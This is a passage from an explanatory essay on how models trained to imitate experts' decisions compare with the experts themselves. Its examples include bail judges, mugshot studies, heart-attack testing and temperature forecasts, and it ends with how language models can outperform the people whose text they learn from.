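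| Most or all people err in the same direction | Compare their decisions with later results or an independent check | Keeps the error and may apply it more consistently | Labels that don't depend on the same prejudice |
| Nobody sees what happens to rejected cases | Look for kinds of case that people almost never accept | Goes on rejecting them | Accepting some of them, at random or through exploration |

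An error can belong in more than one row. If 60 per cent of screeners reject career changers, the other 40 per cent still interview some, and the results can show that the majority is wrong. If every screener rejects them, the error is both shared and hidden, and the company's own records can't reveal it, whichever label the model is trained on.

An organisation has to accept some people it would normally turn away to find a hidden error. An interview that doesn't lead to a hire takes only a few hours of employees' time, and the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was still well above the recruiters'. Courts and hospitals can't experiment so freely, because a wrong decision to release a defendant or withhold a treatment may injure someone.

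## What can predicting experts' decisions reveal about their errors?

An imitation model copies the consistent patterns in people's decisions, including their shared errors. This is a drawback if the model makes decisions, but it helps researchers find the errors. They can compare a prediction of what people will decide with a separate prediction of what will happen, and look for facts that people weigh too heavily or neglect.

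In bail, the method has four steps:

1. Train an imitation model on the recorded facts. It gives each defendant a predicted chance of jail, *J*.
2. Train a second model on whether released defendants came to court. It uses the same facts to give each defendant a predicted risk of missing court, *m*.
3. Among defendants with the same *m*, look for facts that raise or lower *J*.
4. Among defendants with the same *J*, look for facts that raise or lower the rate of missed court dates.

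Suppose that, among defendants with a 20 per cent risk of missing court, judges jail 45 per cent of those charged with violence and 25 per cent of the rest. The judges may be giving the charge too much weight. Suppose also that, among defendants with a 30 per cent chance of being jailed, those who have missed court before would miss it again 35 per cent of the time if released, and the others only 10 per cent of the time. The judges may then be giving past attendance too little weight.

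Neither pattern proves a mistake, because each has other possible explanations:

| Pattern | Possible mistake | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changes the decision but not the outcome | People give it too much weight | They have another aim, such as preventing violence, or the fact goes with private information |
| A fact changes the outcome but not the decision | People give it too little weight | They didn't know the fact, or the law forbids them to use it |
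| People decide differently on the same recorded facts | Noise | Private information |

A gap in the outcome-trained model can also look like a mistake by the judge. If the model had too little data to learn that people who live far from the courthouse often miss court, judges who correctly took distance into account would seem to be overreacting to it. Selective labels make such gaps more likely because the model learns only from defendants judges released.

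### High-risk defendants

Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to find which New York defendants judges treated least consistently. They sorted defendants into fifths by predicted risk of missing court, then compared defendants' predicted chances of jail within each fifth. In the lowest-risk groups, nearly everyone had a low chance of jail. In the highest-risk group, some defendants had a high chance of jail, but others had a low one, as if judges thought they were low-risk. Judges did jail defendants with a higher predicted chance of jail more often, so the imitation model's predictions reflected real differences in treatment.

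Bail judges seemed to have most trouble with the riskiest defendants. The riskiest 1 per cent had a predicted risk of 62.6 per cent, yet judges released 48.5 per cent of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court. School principals, by contrast, can identify their best and worst teachers but have trouble ranking those in the middle, according to research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite.

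Judges' moods can't explain the spread in predicted jailing, because the imitation model uses only the recorded facts. Some of those facts must influence judges' decisions too much or too little, given how they affect the risk. However, the contrast between the groups probably exaggerates the problem. Jailing rates can't vary much within a group whose average is close to zero. The highest-risk fifth also probably covers a wider range of risks than the lowest, so some of its members deserved different treatment.

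Researchers have tested for racial bias by comparing rearrest rates among Black and white defendants with similar chances of release. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe one such study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang. If judges held both groups to the same standard, borderline defendants in each group should have had similar rearrest rates after release. Borderline Black defendants had lower rates, which suggests that judges released Black defendants only at a lower risk. A later study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the Black–white gap in release rates to discrimination.

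Some influences on decisions are so clearly irrelevant that we can recognise them as errors without a model of outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study of Louisiana judges, who gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. The effect was larger for judges who had studied at that university. But researchers had to think of football before they could test its effect, and judges may respond to many things that no researcher has thought of.

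### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, searched for such influences by training a neural network to predict detention from the defendant's mugshot alone. The photographs came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where police take them shortly before the bail hearing, so they show roughly what the judge sees.

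The researchers had 51,751 usable cases from 2017 to 2020. They trained their models on 22,696 of these and reported results for another 9,604. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and found similar results. Holding these cases back guards against trying many models and reporting whichever happens to fit the test cases best.

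A second model used gradient-boosted trees to predict detention from the current charge, criminal record, age and gender. Given one defendant who was jailed and one who was released, this model and the mugshot network together gave the jailed one the higher score 78.0 per cent of the time. The network alone did so 62.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so the network's improvement over chance was 44.6 per cent of the combination's (12.5 points out of 28). The combination explained 11 per cent of the variation in detention and the network alone explained 3 per cent, about 27 per cent as much.

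The paper's statement that the face accounts for up to half of the *predictable* variation is based on these figures. Nearly nine-tenths of the variation in detention was not predictable from either the photograph or the file. Some of the network's predictive power comes from information that the file already contains, such as gender, so the figures don't show how much the face adds to the file.

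The differences in detention were still large. Judges jailed 23.3 per cent of defendants overall, but the rate was 20.4 points higher for the quarter with the highest mugshot scores than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap between men and women was 10.2 points, and between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes 4.8 points. (The comparison favours the mugshot score, because training had already combined everything useful in the picture into one number.)

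### Is it just risk, race or a trustworthy look?

Judges might use appearance as a guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by calculating how much rearrest risk would have to rise with the mugshot score to justify the judges' response to it. A 10-point rise in predicted rearrest risk went with a 6.1-point rise in detention, while a 10-point rise in the mugshot score went with a 7.0-point rise. If judges cared about the face only as a sign of rearrest risk, a 10-point rise in the score would have to correspond to an 11.4-point rise in risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to a 6.1-point rise in risk.

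Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For the average to reach 11.4, the relationship would have to be almost five times as strong among them as among those released. The jailed defendants with the highest scores would then have a rearrest risk 59 points higher than those with the lowest. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider this implausible, since a felony arrest, rather than one for a lesser crime, goes with a difference of only 7.8 points.

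They tentatively conclude that the judges are making an error. The calculation suggests that judges overreact to appearance, though appearance may still be related to rearrest. Even among released defendants, the figures imply a difference of about 13 points in rearrest between the highest and lowest quarters of the mugshot score. Some of that difference may arise because police, too, are quicker to arrest people with a certain look. The calculation also leaves out missed court dates, which judges in most places may consider. If appearance predicted those, judges' use of it would wrongly count as an error.

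To find out whether the network had merely rediscovered known biases, the researchers paid people online to rate the photographs for skin tone and four traits that earlier psychological research had linked to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other people looked at pairs of defendants of the same gender and race and similar age, and guessed which one a judge had jailed. They earned five cents for each correct guess and learned the answer after each pair.

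These ratings and guesses, together with age, gender and race, explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Gender alone explained 19.5 per cent. With gender and age held constant, Black defendants' scores were 0.3 points higher than white defendants', a difference that could be due to chance. Racial bias could still affect the judges' decisions in ways that a mugshot score doesn't capture.

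The more important test is whether the score still predicts judges' decisions after accounting for the known traits. The first row of the table uses only the network's score, and the last row combines that score with everything else.

| What the researchers used to predict detention | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Mugshot score | 3.3% |
| Demographic facts, skin tone and the four rated traits | 1.6% |
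| All of these, plus people's guesses | 3.8% |

Adding the known traits and guesses reduced the weight on the mugshot score by only about a ninth, from 0.70 to 0.62, so they did not account for most of what the network had learned. People guessed correctly 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but their task was harder than the network's because the pairs were matched on gender, the most useful single clue.

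### Turning the score into something people can name

A network with millions of parameters can predict detention without revealing which features of a face matter. A common remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that predicts age, the map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would show only which parts of the face matter, not what changes to them would raise or lower the prediction.

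The researchers generated pairs of faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. Changing pixels simply to raise the prediction soon produces a picture that no longer looks like a face, because most combinations of pixels are not faces. The researchers therefore used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce synthetic mugshots while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first network can produce realistic faces and vary them gradually. The researchers started from one synthetic face and changed it step by step to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention.

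They then showed these pairs to people who had no part in the research and asked which face had the higher predicted chance of being jailed. At first, participants did only slightly better than random guessing, but they reached nearly 70 per cent accuracy with payment and feedback. When asked to describe the difference, many said the face less likely to be jailed looked well-groomed. A separate group rated real mugshots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's scores. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a wide or puffy face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

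Both features predicted actual detention after adjustment for demographic facts and the four psychological traits. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower in the best-groomed quarter of defendants than in the worst-groomed, and 7 points lower in the quarter with the heaviest faces than in the quarter with the least heavy. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either pattern. Having outside participants examine the ambiguous pictures matters because researchers who examine them themselves may see whatever they already suspect.

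The correlations don't prove that a defendant's appearance affects the judge's decision. The study counts defendants as released only if they left without paying or paid their bail within three days, so a dishevelled defendant may be in jail because of poverty, not the judge's reaction. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the features don't seem to be mere proxies for socioeconomic status, drug use or mental health. They also ran an experiment in which people acted as judges after seeing a criminal record next to a randomly altered face. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. This is good evidence that such features can affect decisions, but the participants were not judges and the cases were hypothetical.

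The finding also complicates the case for the predicted judge in New York, which was not given photographs. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that the model benefited partly from discarding judges' reactions to defendants' appearance. If judges react to faces in the same way, they share an error, and a model given the photographs would learn to repeat it. That model would predict judges better but might rank defendants worse, much as the chess network that was given the time on the clock copied hurried players' blunders more closely.

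### Who gets tested for a heart attack?

In an emergency department, a similar comparison can detect both over-testing and under-testing. Doctors must decide whether to test patients with chest pain, nausea or trouble breathing for a blocked artery. An electrocardiogram and blood tests are easy but often inconclusive. A stress test, which examines the heart under exertion, or a catheter threaded into its arteries gives a clearer answer. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) puts the death rate from a recent heart attack at 10 to 20 per cent and says treatment roughly halves deaths and lasting damage.

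Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, predicted each patient's risk and compared it with the doctor's decision about whether to test. Their model uses some of the facts available to the doctor to predict whether one of the clearer tests would be positive. It was trained on outcomes, but the researchers used it to study doctors' decisions rather than replace them.

They found that doctors tested some patients who were predictably at low risk and didn't test others who were equally predictably at high risk. Waste is usually judged by the average result of all tests, which hides this pattern. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients and 100 have a blockage. If half the patients tested had a 1 per cent risk and half had a 19 per cent risk, testing the low-risk half found only five of the blockages. Suppose another 200 patients with a 15 per cent risk went untested.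 Moving 200 tests to them from the low-risk group would miss about two blockages and find about 30, at no extra cost.

An earlier version of the study, *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), used insurance claims from Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people. It found that the average test was marginally cost-effective, but that tests on the lowest-risk patients were very poor value. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) says up to 90 per cent of tests are wasted. That figure should be read with caution, because a negative result doesn't make a test a mistake. If it were right to test everyone with a 10 per cent risk, 90 per cent of those tests would still come back negative.

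Selective labels are a problem here too, because an untested patient has no test result. A doctor may also have noticed something reassuring that isn't in the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used patients' later health to judge whether a doctor whose decision didn't match the predicted risk had made a mistake or had good reason for the decision. The low-risk patients whom doctors tested did not benefit from the test.

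Comparing hospital shifts provides a further check, much like comparing lenient and strict bail judges. Some shifts test more than others, and if similar patients arrive on both, differences in their outcomes show what the additional tests achieve. If doctors left untested only patients they correctly knew to be safe, high-risk patients who arrived on a low-testing shift should do no worse than those on a high-testing shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison confirmed both kinds of error.

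Incentives alone can't easily explain the results. A doctor who fears a lawsuit or earns money from tests might test too many people, and one under pressure to save money might test too few. Either incentive would change the level of risk at which the doctor orders a test, but the doctor should still test the riskiest patients first. A hospital that responded to over-testing by discouraging tests in general could therefore make under-testing worse.

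Mullainathan and Obermeyer offer two explanations for doctors' errors, though they call their evidence suggestive. One is that doctors use too simple a model of risk, which leaves out facts that would help. The other is that they give too much weight to symptoms that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Chest pain does matter, but doctors can still overreact to it. Among patients with the same overall risk, those with chest pain would then get too many tests and those with less typical symptoms too few.

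### Could other aims or private information explain the decisions?

Judges and doctors can answer all of these comparisons by saying they had other aims or knew something the researchers didn't. The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a statistical test in 2022 that assumes much of this defence is true. Rambachan and Ludwig applied it to the New York bail records for the UChicago Crime Lab in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024).

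The test allows a judge to have any private information and to strike any balance between the harm of a missed court date and the harm of jailing someone needlessly. That balance may also vary with a few recorded facts that the researchers choose in advance, such as age. Among defendants who share those facts, the judge must release people below a single risk threshold and jail those above it. In any risk group, the people released must then miss court at an average rate no higher than the threshold, and the people jailed would have to miss it at an average rate no lower than the threshold if released.

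An invented example shows how records can contradict this. Suppose a strict judge hears 100 low-risk defendants and releases 80, of whom four miss court. A lenient judge hears 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom six miss court. Even if all five defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, the total would be only 11 in 100. If the same limit applies to the strict judge's defendants, and four of those released missed court, then at most seven of the 20 jailed would have done so, or 35 per cent. Now suppose 45 per cent of the high-risk defendants released by the strict judge missed court. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 45 per cent to explain those releases, but no more than 35 per cent to explain the jailing of low-risk defendants. Whatever private information the judge had, these decisions could not have come from accurate predictions and a single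 threshold.

Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and examined the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. The table shows how many judges failed. The last column uses a stricter standard because testing 25 judges makes it more likely that at least one will fail by chance.

| Facts that may change a judge's threshold | Judges who failed, out of 25 | Judges who failed the stricter standard |
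|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

If every judge predicted risk accurately, only about one would fail the ordinary test by chance. The often-quoted figure of at least 20 per cent is the smallest number in the last column, five judges out of 25. Those 25 were the city's busiest judges, not a sample of all of them. The judges who passed were not necessarily accurate, because the test does not count a pattern as an error if private information could explain it.

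When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for other aims, by assuming judges might weigh missed court dates, non-violent rearrests and violent rearrests separately, at least 20 per cent of judges still failed. The results were similar when they treated the decision as whether to impose bail conditions, which reduces the concern that some defendants were in jail only because they couldn't pay.

The judges who failed tended to underreact to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. The largest contradictions all involved the two lowest or two highest of the ten risk groups. This pattern fits the uneven treatment of high-risk defendants that Kleinberg and colleagues found. It is also compatible with evidence, cited by Ludwig and Mullainathan, that judges put too much weight on the current charge. A judge who jails people for serious charges and releases them for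 minor ones, whatever their history of missing court, underreacts to their overall risk.

Judges passed the test when Rambachan and Ludwig applied it only to the six middle groups. Passing is weaker evidence of good judgment than it may seem, because those groups differ less in risk, so a judge has to make larger mistakes to produce a contradiction.

The test still assumes that private information can affect how risky a defendant seems, but not how much the judge minds jailing that person. Nobody can check this assumption from the records. A judge who releases mothers because nobody else can look after their children violates it. If those mothers also miss court more often, the judge could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. Allowing the threshold to vary with age or charge doesn't help if the records don't include information about children.

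A judge's failure also doesn't guarantee that a formula would do better. Rambachan and Ludwig write in their introduction that, under a range of assumptions, replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule would be at least as good as keeping them. The detailed results are more mixed, because they depend on how much harm one assigns to jailing someone who would have come to court. For values between 0.3 and 0.8 on the paper's scale, the rule's worst-case result was no better than the judges', and sometimes worse. Because the largest contradictions involved the safest and riskiest defendants, Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated a narrower rule that replaces the judge only in the two lowest and two highest risk groups.

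## What do the people know that the model leaves out?

An imitation model discards whatever part of a person's decisions it doesn't predict. This removes noise, but it also removes the effect of private information, such as a judge's knowledge that a defendant has just entered drug treatment. Researchers can find out whether losing the noise or losing the information matters more by examining the cases where the person and the model disagree.

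Comparing a person with a model is fair only if both make the same number of positive decisions, as in the New York bail study. Suppose a judge and a model would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants, and they agree on 700 of them. The judge also releases 100 people whom the model would jail, and the model would release 100 others whom the judge jails. Any difference in results comes from these 200 people. If 20 of the judge's 100 miss court and only 15 of the model's 100 would have, the judge's departures from the model made the results worse.

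Judges' departures from the model can contain useful information even when they do harm. To detect it, researchers can check whether, among defendants with the same model score, those the judge considered risky do worse than the others. If they do, the judge's assessment contains information that the score lacks, and combining the two could work better than using either alone.

### Judges who overrule a risk tool

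*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city with a risk tool at equal release rates. The tool adds up points for facts that predicted misconduct in past cases, such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. The tool recommends jail for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for new arrests.

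Judges saw the scores and the recommendation but could overrule it for any reason. The city's 62 judges did so in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They released 54 per cent of the people the tool recommended jailing, and jailed 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

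Selective labels were again the main obstacle. Judges working the same shifts were assigned defendants more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could treat the defendants each judge saw as similar. For everyone below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to extend far. For all defendants together, the estimate was 14.7 per cent. By repeating this for different scores, they estimated the misconduct rate the tool would achieve at each judge's release rate.

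The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error on that estimate is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about two-fifths to nearly all. Their 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90 per cent figure.

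The result hardly changed when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges beyond that point. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. The figure was 91 per cent when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases also predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between them were not just luck.

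These judges were working with the tool, and their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to jail. Albright's Kentucky study suggests that a judge who follows the tool doesn't necessarily agree with it.

### Comparing judges with models of themselves

The risk tool learned from outcomes, but Angelova and colleagues also trained models to imitate the judges. They put judges with at least a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the tool in a less accurate group, and everyone else in a more accurate group. They then trained a model on each group's release decisions, using only the facts available to the tool, and set it to release as many people as each judge had.

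The less accurate judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the tool's. The model of their decisions accounted for only 0.7 points of this gap, and the other 2.8 came from decisions the model couldn't predict. For these judges, departures from the model did more harm than good, as they did for the New York judges whom the predicted judge outperformed.

The more accurate judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's, while the rate for the model of their decisions was within 0.2 points of the tool's. Nearly all of the judges' advantage therefore came from the part of their decisions that a model trained to imitate them leaves out.

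The averages imply that the less accurate group heard roughly four-fifths of the cases. On that rough calculation, replacing every judge with the model would cut the misconduct rate by nearly 2 points. Replacing only the less accurate judges would cut it by slightly more, because the court would keep what the other judges know. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to group them reliably. The researchers also sorted the judges using the same results they then compared, so luck probably exaggerates the gap between the groups. A stricter test would sort judges using half their cases and compare them with their models on the other half.

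### What the better judges did differently

The two groups overruled the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Experience, politics and legal training didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

The less accurate judges were harder than the better judges on people who had no telephone number or lived outside the state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct. When the researchers added such facts to the imitation models, the results changed only slightly, so most of the better judges' advantage remained unexplained.

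Less accurate judges were also more likely to react to an irrelevant event. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the less accurate judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the more accurate judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the stricter decisions didn't detectably reduce misconduct among the people released. An imitation model without data on the preceding case would leave this reaction out.

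Better prediction may not explain the whole difference. The more accurate judges ordered supervision 12.8 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often, whereas the less accurate judges relied more on money bail. Supervision or treatment may have prevented some misconduct, in which case the more accurate judges were partly changing the outcome as well as predicting it. In a survey of 28 judges, the more accurate ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less to race, which fits either explanation.

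### Human knowledge and noise in temperature forecasts

In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured separately how much people gain from a model built for other places and how much they gain from having their own noise removed. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for one US city, one city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere.

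Some randomly chosen participants had help from a model. They picked one of 18 large US cities, saw a curve of its temperatures through the year, and then made their own estimates for the target city. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and replaced the estimates with the curve's values. This method, called judgmental bootstrapping, needs no temperature records from the target city.

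The table gives the average errors in degrees Fahrenheit. The gain from smoothing is the total reduction minus the reduction from seeing the US model.

| Target city | Error without help | Reduction from seeing the US model | Further reduction from smoothing | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 | 4.8 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
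| Southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Removing noise accounted for about two-fifths of the gain for southern cities and none of it for US ones. Replacing each estimate with the average of the same person's estimates for the previous and following months worked about as well as fitting a curve.

Much of the gain from seeing the model came from the temperature data behind the curve rather than from human knowledge. People contributed by choosing a suitable comparison city. The most popular choice was the closest match for five of the eight US targets, but for only one of the eight southern targets. People could also adjust the curve, but their adjustments made it less accurate for US cities and had little effect on average for southern cities.

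The exception was the 10% of participants who scored highest on a weather quiz. Their adjustments greatly reduced the error for cities in the southern hemisphere, where summer falls in December and January and the model's assumptions failed. The adjustments had little effect for northern-hemisphere cities outside the US and slightly increased the error for US cities, which the model already fitted.

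Smoothing can't supply this knowledge. If somebody wrongly believes that July is hot in Sydney, the fitted curve will also peak in July. The experiment used members of the public and tested each curve on the same months it was fitted to, so it doesn't show how well a model of experts' adjusted forecasts would work on new cases.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Instead of choosing between a person and a model, an organisation can give more weight to whichever is more confident about the case. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with logistic regression. For a question with two options, the method in outline is to calculate

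score = *w*₁·*c*₁·*a*₁ + *w*₂·*c*₂·*a*₂ + …

Here *a* is +1 if a team member chooses the first option and −1 if they choose the second, *c* is that member's confidence, and *w* is a weight learned from questions with known answers. The team chooses the first option if the score is above zero.

A person who is less accurate than a program overall can still improve its results. Suppose the program answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the person answers 65. On ten of those questions, the program has low confidence and gets six right, while the person is confident and gets nine right. Using the person's answers to those ten raises the total to 83. This works only if the person and the program tend to be more accurate when their confidence is higher, and if they make different mistakes.

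Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on a task where neuroscientists and language models had to tell real summaries of studies from versions with altered results. They used 100 pairs of summaries and 503 answers from 171 experts. The three language models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family, were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert still improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding an expert did not always help.

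They also tested the method on 1,200 photographs distorted by visual noise. At the higher noise level, most of the image-recognition programs outperformed people, but adding a person improved every team of one or two programs. Ignoring confidence didn't change the results here, so the gain seems to have come simply from combining people and programs that made different mistakes.

Yáñez and colleagues chose language models that were not the best at the neuroscience task, because a person can add little to a far superior model. The Llama 2 models they used date from 2023, so the benefit of adding a person may be smaller with current models.

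If a model trained to imitate judges gives a 95 per cent chance that a judge would jail a defendant, that figure is the probability of the judge's decision, not a measure of the defendant's risk. When nearly all judges make the same mistake, the model will repeat it with high confidence. An organisation therefore has to check the model's confidence against outcomes before using it to weigh answers.

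### Asking people to reconsider their own decisions

People can also keep the final decision while a model points out decisions that may contain lapses. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues tested this in *(De)Noise* (2024) with 643 people, who estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and could then revise their answers.

The researchers first asked other people to compare 1,000 pairs of apartments, with 20 people judging each pair. They trained an imitation model on these comparisons, without any prices. In 98.4 per cent of cases, the model correctly predicted which apartment most people would think was more expensive, and in 88.5 per cent it correctly identified which one actually was.

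The model then searched each participant's estimates for pairs that most people would rank the other way. For example, someone might have priced one apartment at $600,000 and another at $900,000 when most people would think the first more expensive. The participant saw both apartments side by side and could change either price, both or neither.

| How participants reviewed their estimates | Average fall in error |
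|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | $7,564 (not significant) |
| In random pairs | $422 (not significant) |
| In pairs that disagreed with the majority's order | $33,132 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the disagreement pointed out | $28,054 |
| One at a time, with a price from an outcome-trained model | $104,863 |

Comparing random pairs of apartments had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the right pairs. Telling people why they were seeing those pairs made no significant difference. Where actual prices were available, a model trained on them helped about three times as much.

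In principle, this method lets people still depart from the majority when they have a good reason. The experiment couldn't test that advantage, because participants saw only the facts the model used. The method also moved their estimates closer to the group's average, so it would tend to preserve an error that most people shared.

### When a departure from the model deserves weight

Departing from the model is most likely to help when a rare fact nearly settles the case. Suppose police find that a defendant has a plane ticket abroad for the next morning. Even 100,000 past cases might contain only a handful like this, too few for a model to learn from, but a judge can see at once that the defendant is likely to flee. However, people can also give too much weight to facts that are merely striking, as the less accurate judges did with out-of-state addresses.

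Another good reason to depart from a model is that conditions have changed. Forecasters who knew that the seasons are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere could correct a US temperature curve for Sydney. People may also notice that a model's inputs are wrong. An earlier draft by Angelova and colleagues cites a study of a child-maltreatment hotline, where workers were more likely to overrule risk scores that the system had miscalculated. When a change affects every case, though, correcting the model is more consistent than leaving each decision-maker to adjust for it. For example, a court that starts sending text-message reminders may need to lower everyone's predicted risk of missing court.

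Information missing from the record should count if it predicts the outcome and the person uses it well. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges rely on, and giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. A court could also ask judges to write down their reason before overruling the model, then compare outcomes for each reason. This would work best for decisions to release someone against the model's advice, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

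## Can language models surpass the people whose text and ratings they learn from?

A language model starts as an imitation model. Developers train it to predict the next word of text that many people wrote, using the same −log(*p*) penalty as the chess networks, and later adjust it with people's ratings of its answers. The chess programs surpassed weak players by leaving out the players' scattered blunders. A language model can also surpass the people who wrote its training text in other ways, because people tend to write about what they know, and the model can combine what several of them wrote.

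### Five mechanisms

Cunningham describes five ways a model that imitates people could answer questions better than they do. The simplest is removing noise. If a hundred web pages give the year of a battle and 30 of them mistype it in different ways, the most common year is still right.

Specialisation can let a model outperform most people without any averaging. Most people can't explain why rivers meander, but most of those who write about it can. A model that predicts the typical written answer will therefore answer like a hydrologist on rivers and an entomologist on beetles. For the same reason, it will repeat what astrologers write about star signs. On subjects where the people who write most know least, such as some conspiracy theories, imitation may produce worse answers than the average person would give. Cunningham also points out a drawback of fine-tuning, which is further training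 on a smaller set of examples. If paid non-specialists write those examples, the model moves towards predicting what they would say. This improves most test scores but could make the model lose some specialist knowledge.

Interpolation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them has. Suppose one customer knows that a coffee, a roll and an egg cost £9 together, and that the coffee and egg cost £6. Another knows the same total, and that the coffee and roll cost £7. Neither can work out the price of the coffee, but a model that learned from both could subtract £3 for the roll and £2 for the egg from the total to get £4. Cunningham cites GPT-3 as a possible real case. It answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although only 0.02 per cent of its training text was Catalan. He infers that it could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knows. This is plausible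 but hard to check, because somebody would have to show that no Catalan speaker knew the answers.

A model may also start from better prior assumptions than people do. Cunningham imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, without accounting for the cycle. If someone gives it the beginning of an observation record for that date, it may continue the record correctly. But such records describe what happened in the sky, so the model would be learning partly from outcomes, not only from people's judgments. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model outperforming people in this way.

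The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply but can't explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive paragraph but couldn't write one. A model that learns to predict their reactions can search through many paragraphs for one they would find persuasive. In one study that Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He cautions that the raters had explicit criteria, while the human writers may have been aiming at something else.

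### Simulated experts in an invented world

These mechanisms are hard to test on real text because nobody knows exactly what each author knew. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues therefore invented a world whose facts they controlled. They took the structure of a database of real facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, which gave about 25,000 people, places and other entities connected by 54,500 facts, such as Glimmerhold's death in Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts, each with their own version of the facts, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

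They distinguish three modes of transcendence:

- In skill denoising, all the experts write about the same things and make independent errors, which the model removes.
- In skill selection, different experts know different subjects, and the model gives the answer of those who know the subject in question.
- In skill generalisation, no expert knows the answer, and the model has to combine facts from several of them.

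These correspond to Cunningham's noise, specialisation and interpolation.

To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert the correct version of a fixed share of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors of the same type, such as one country for another. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. About 20 experts know any given fact, and the other 80 give many different wrong answers. With ten such experts, two or more would know a given fact only 62 per cent of the time, so the right answer would often be no more common than a wrong one. As in chess, the gain depended on a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

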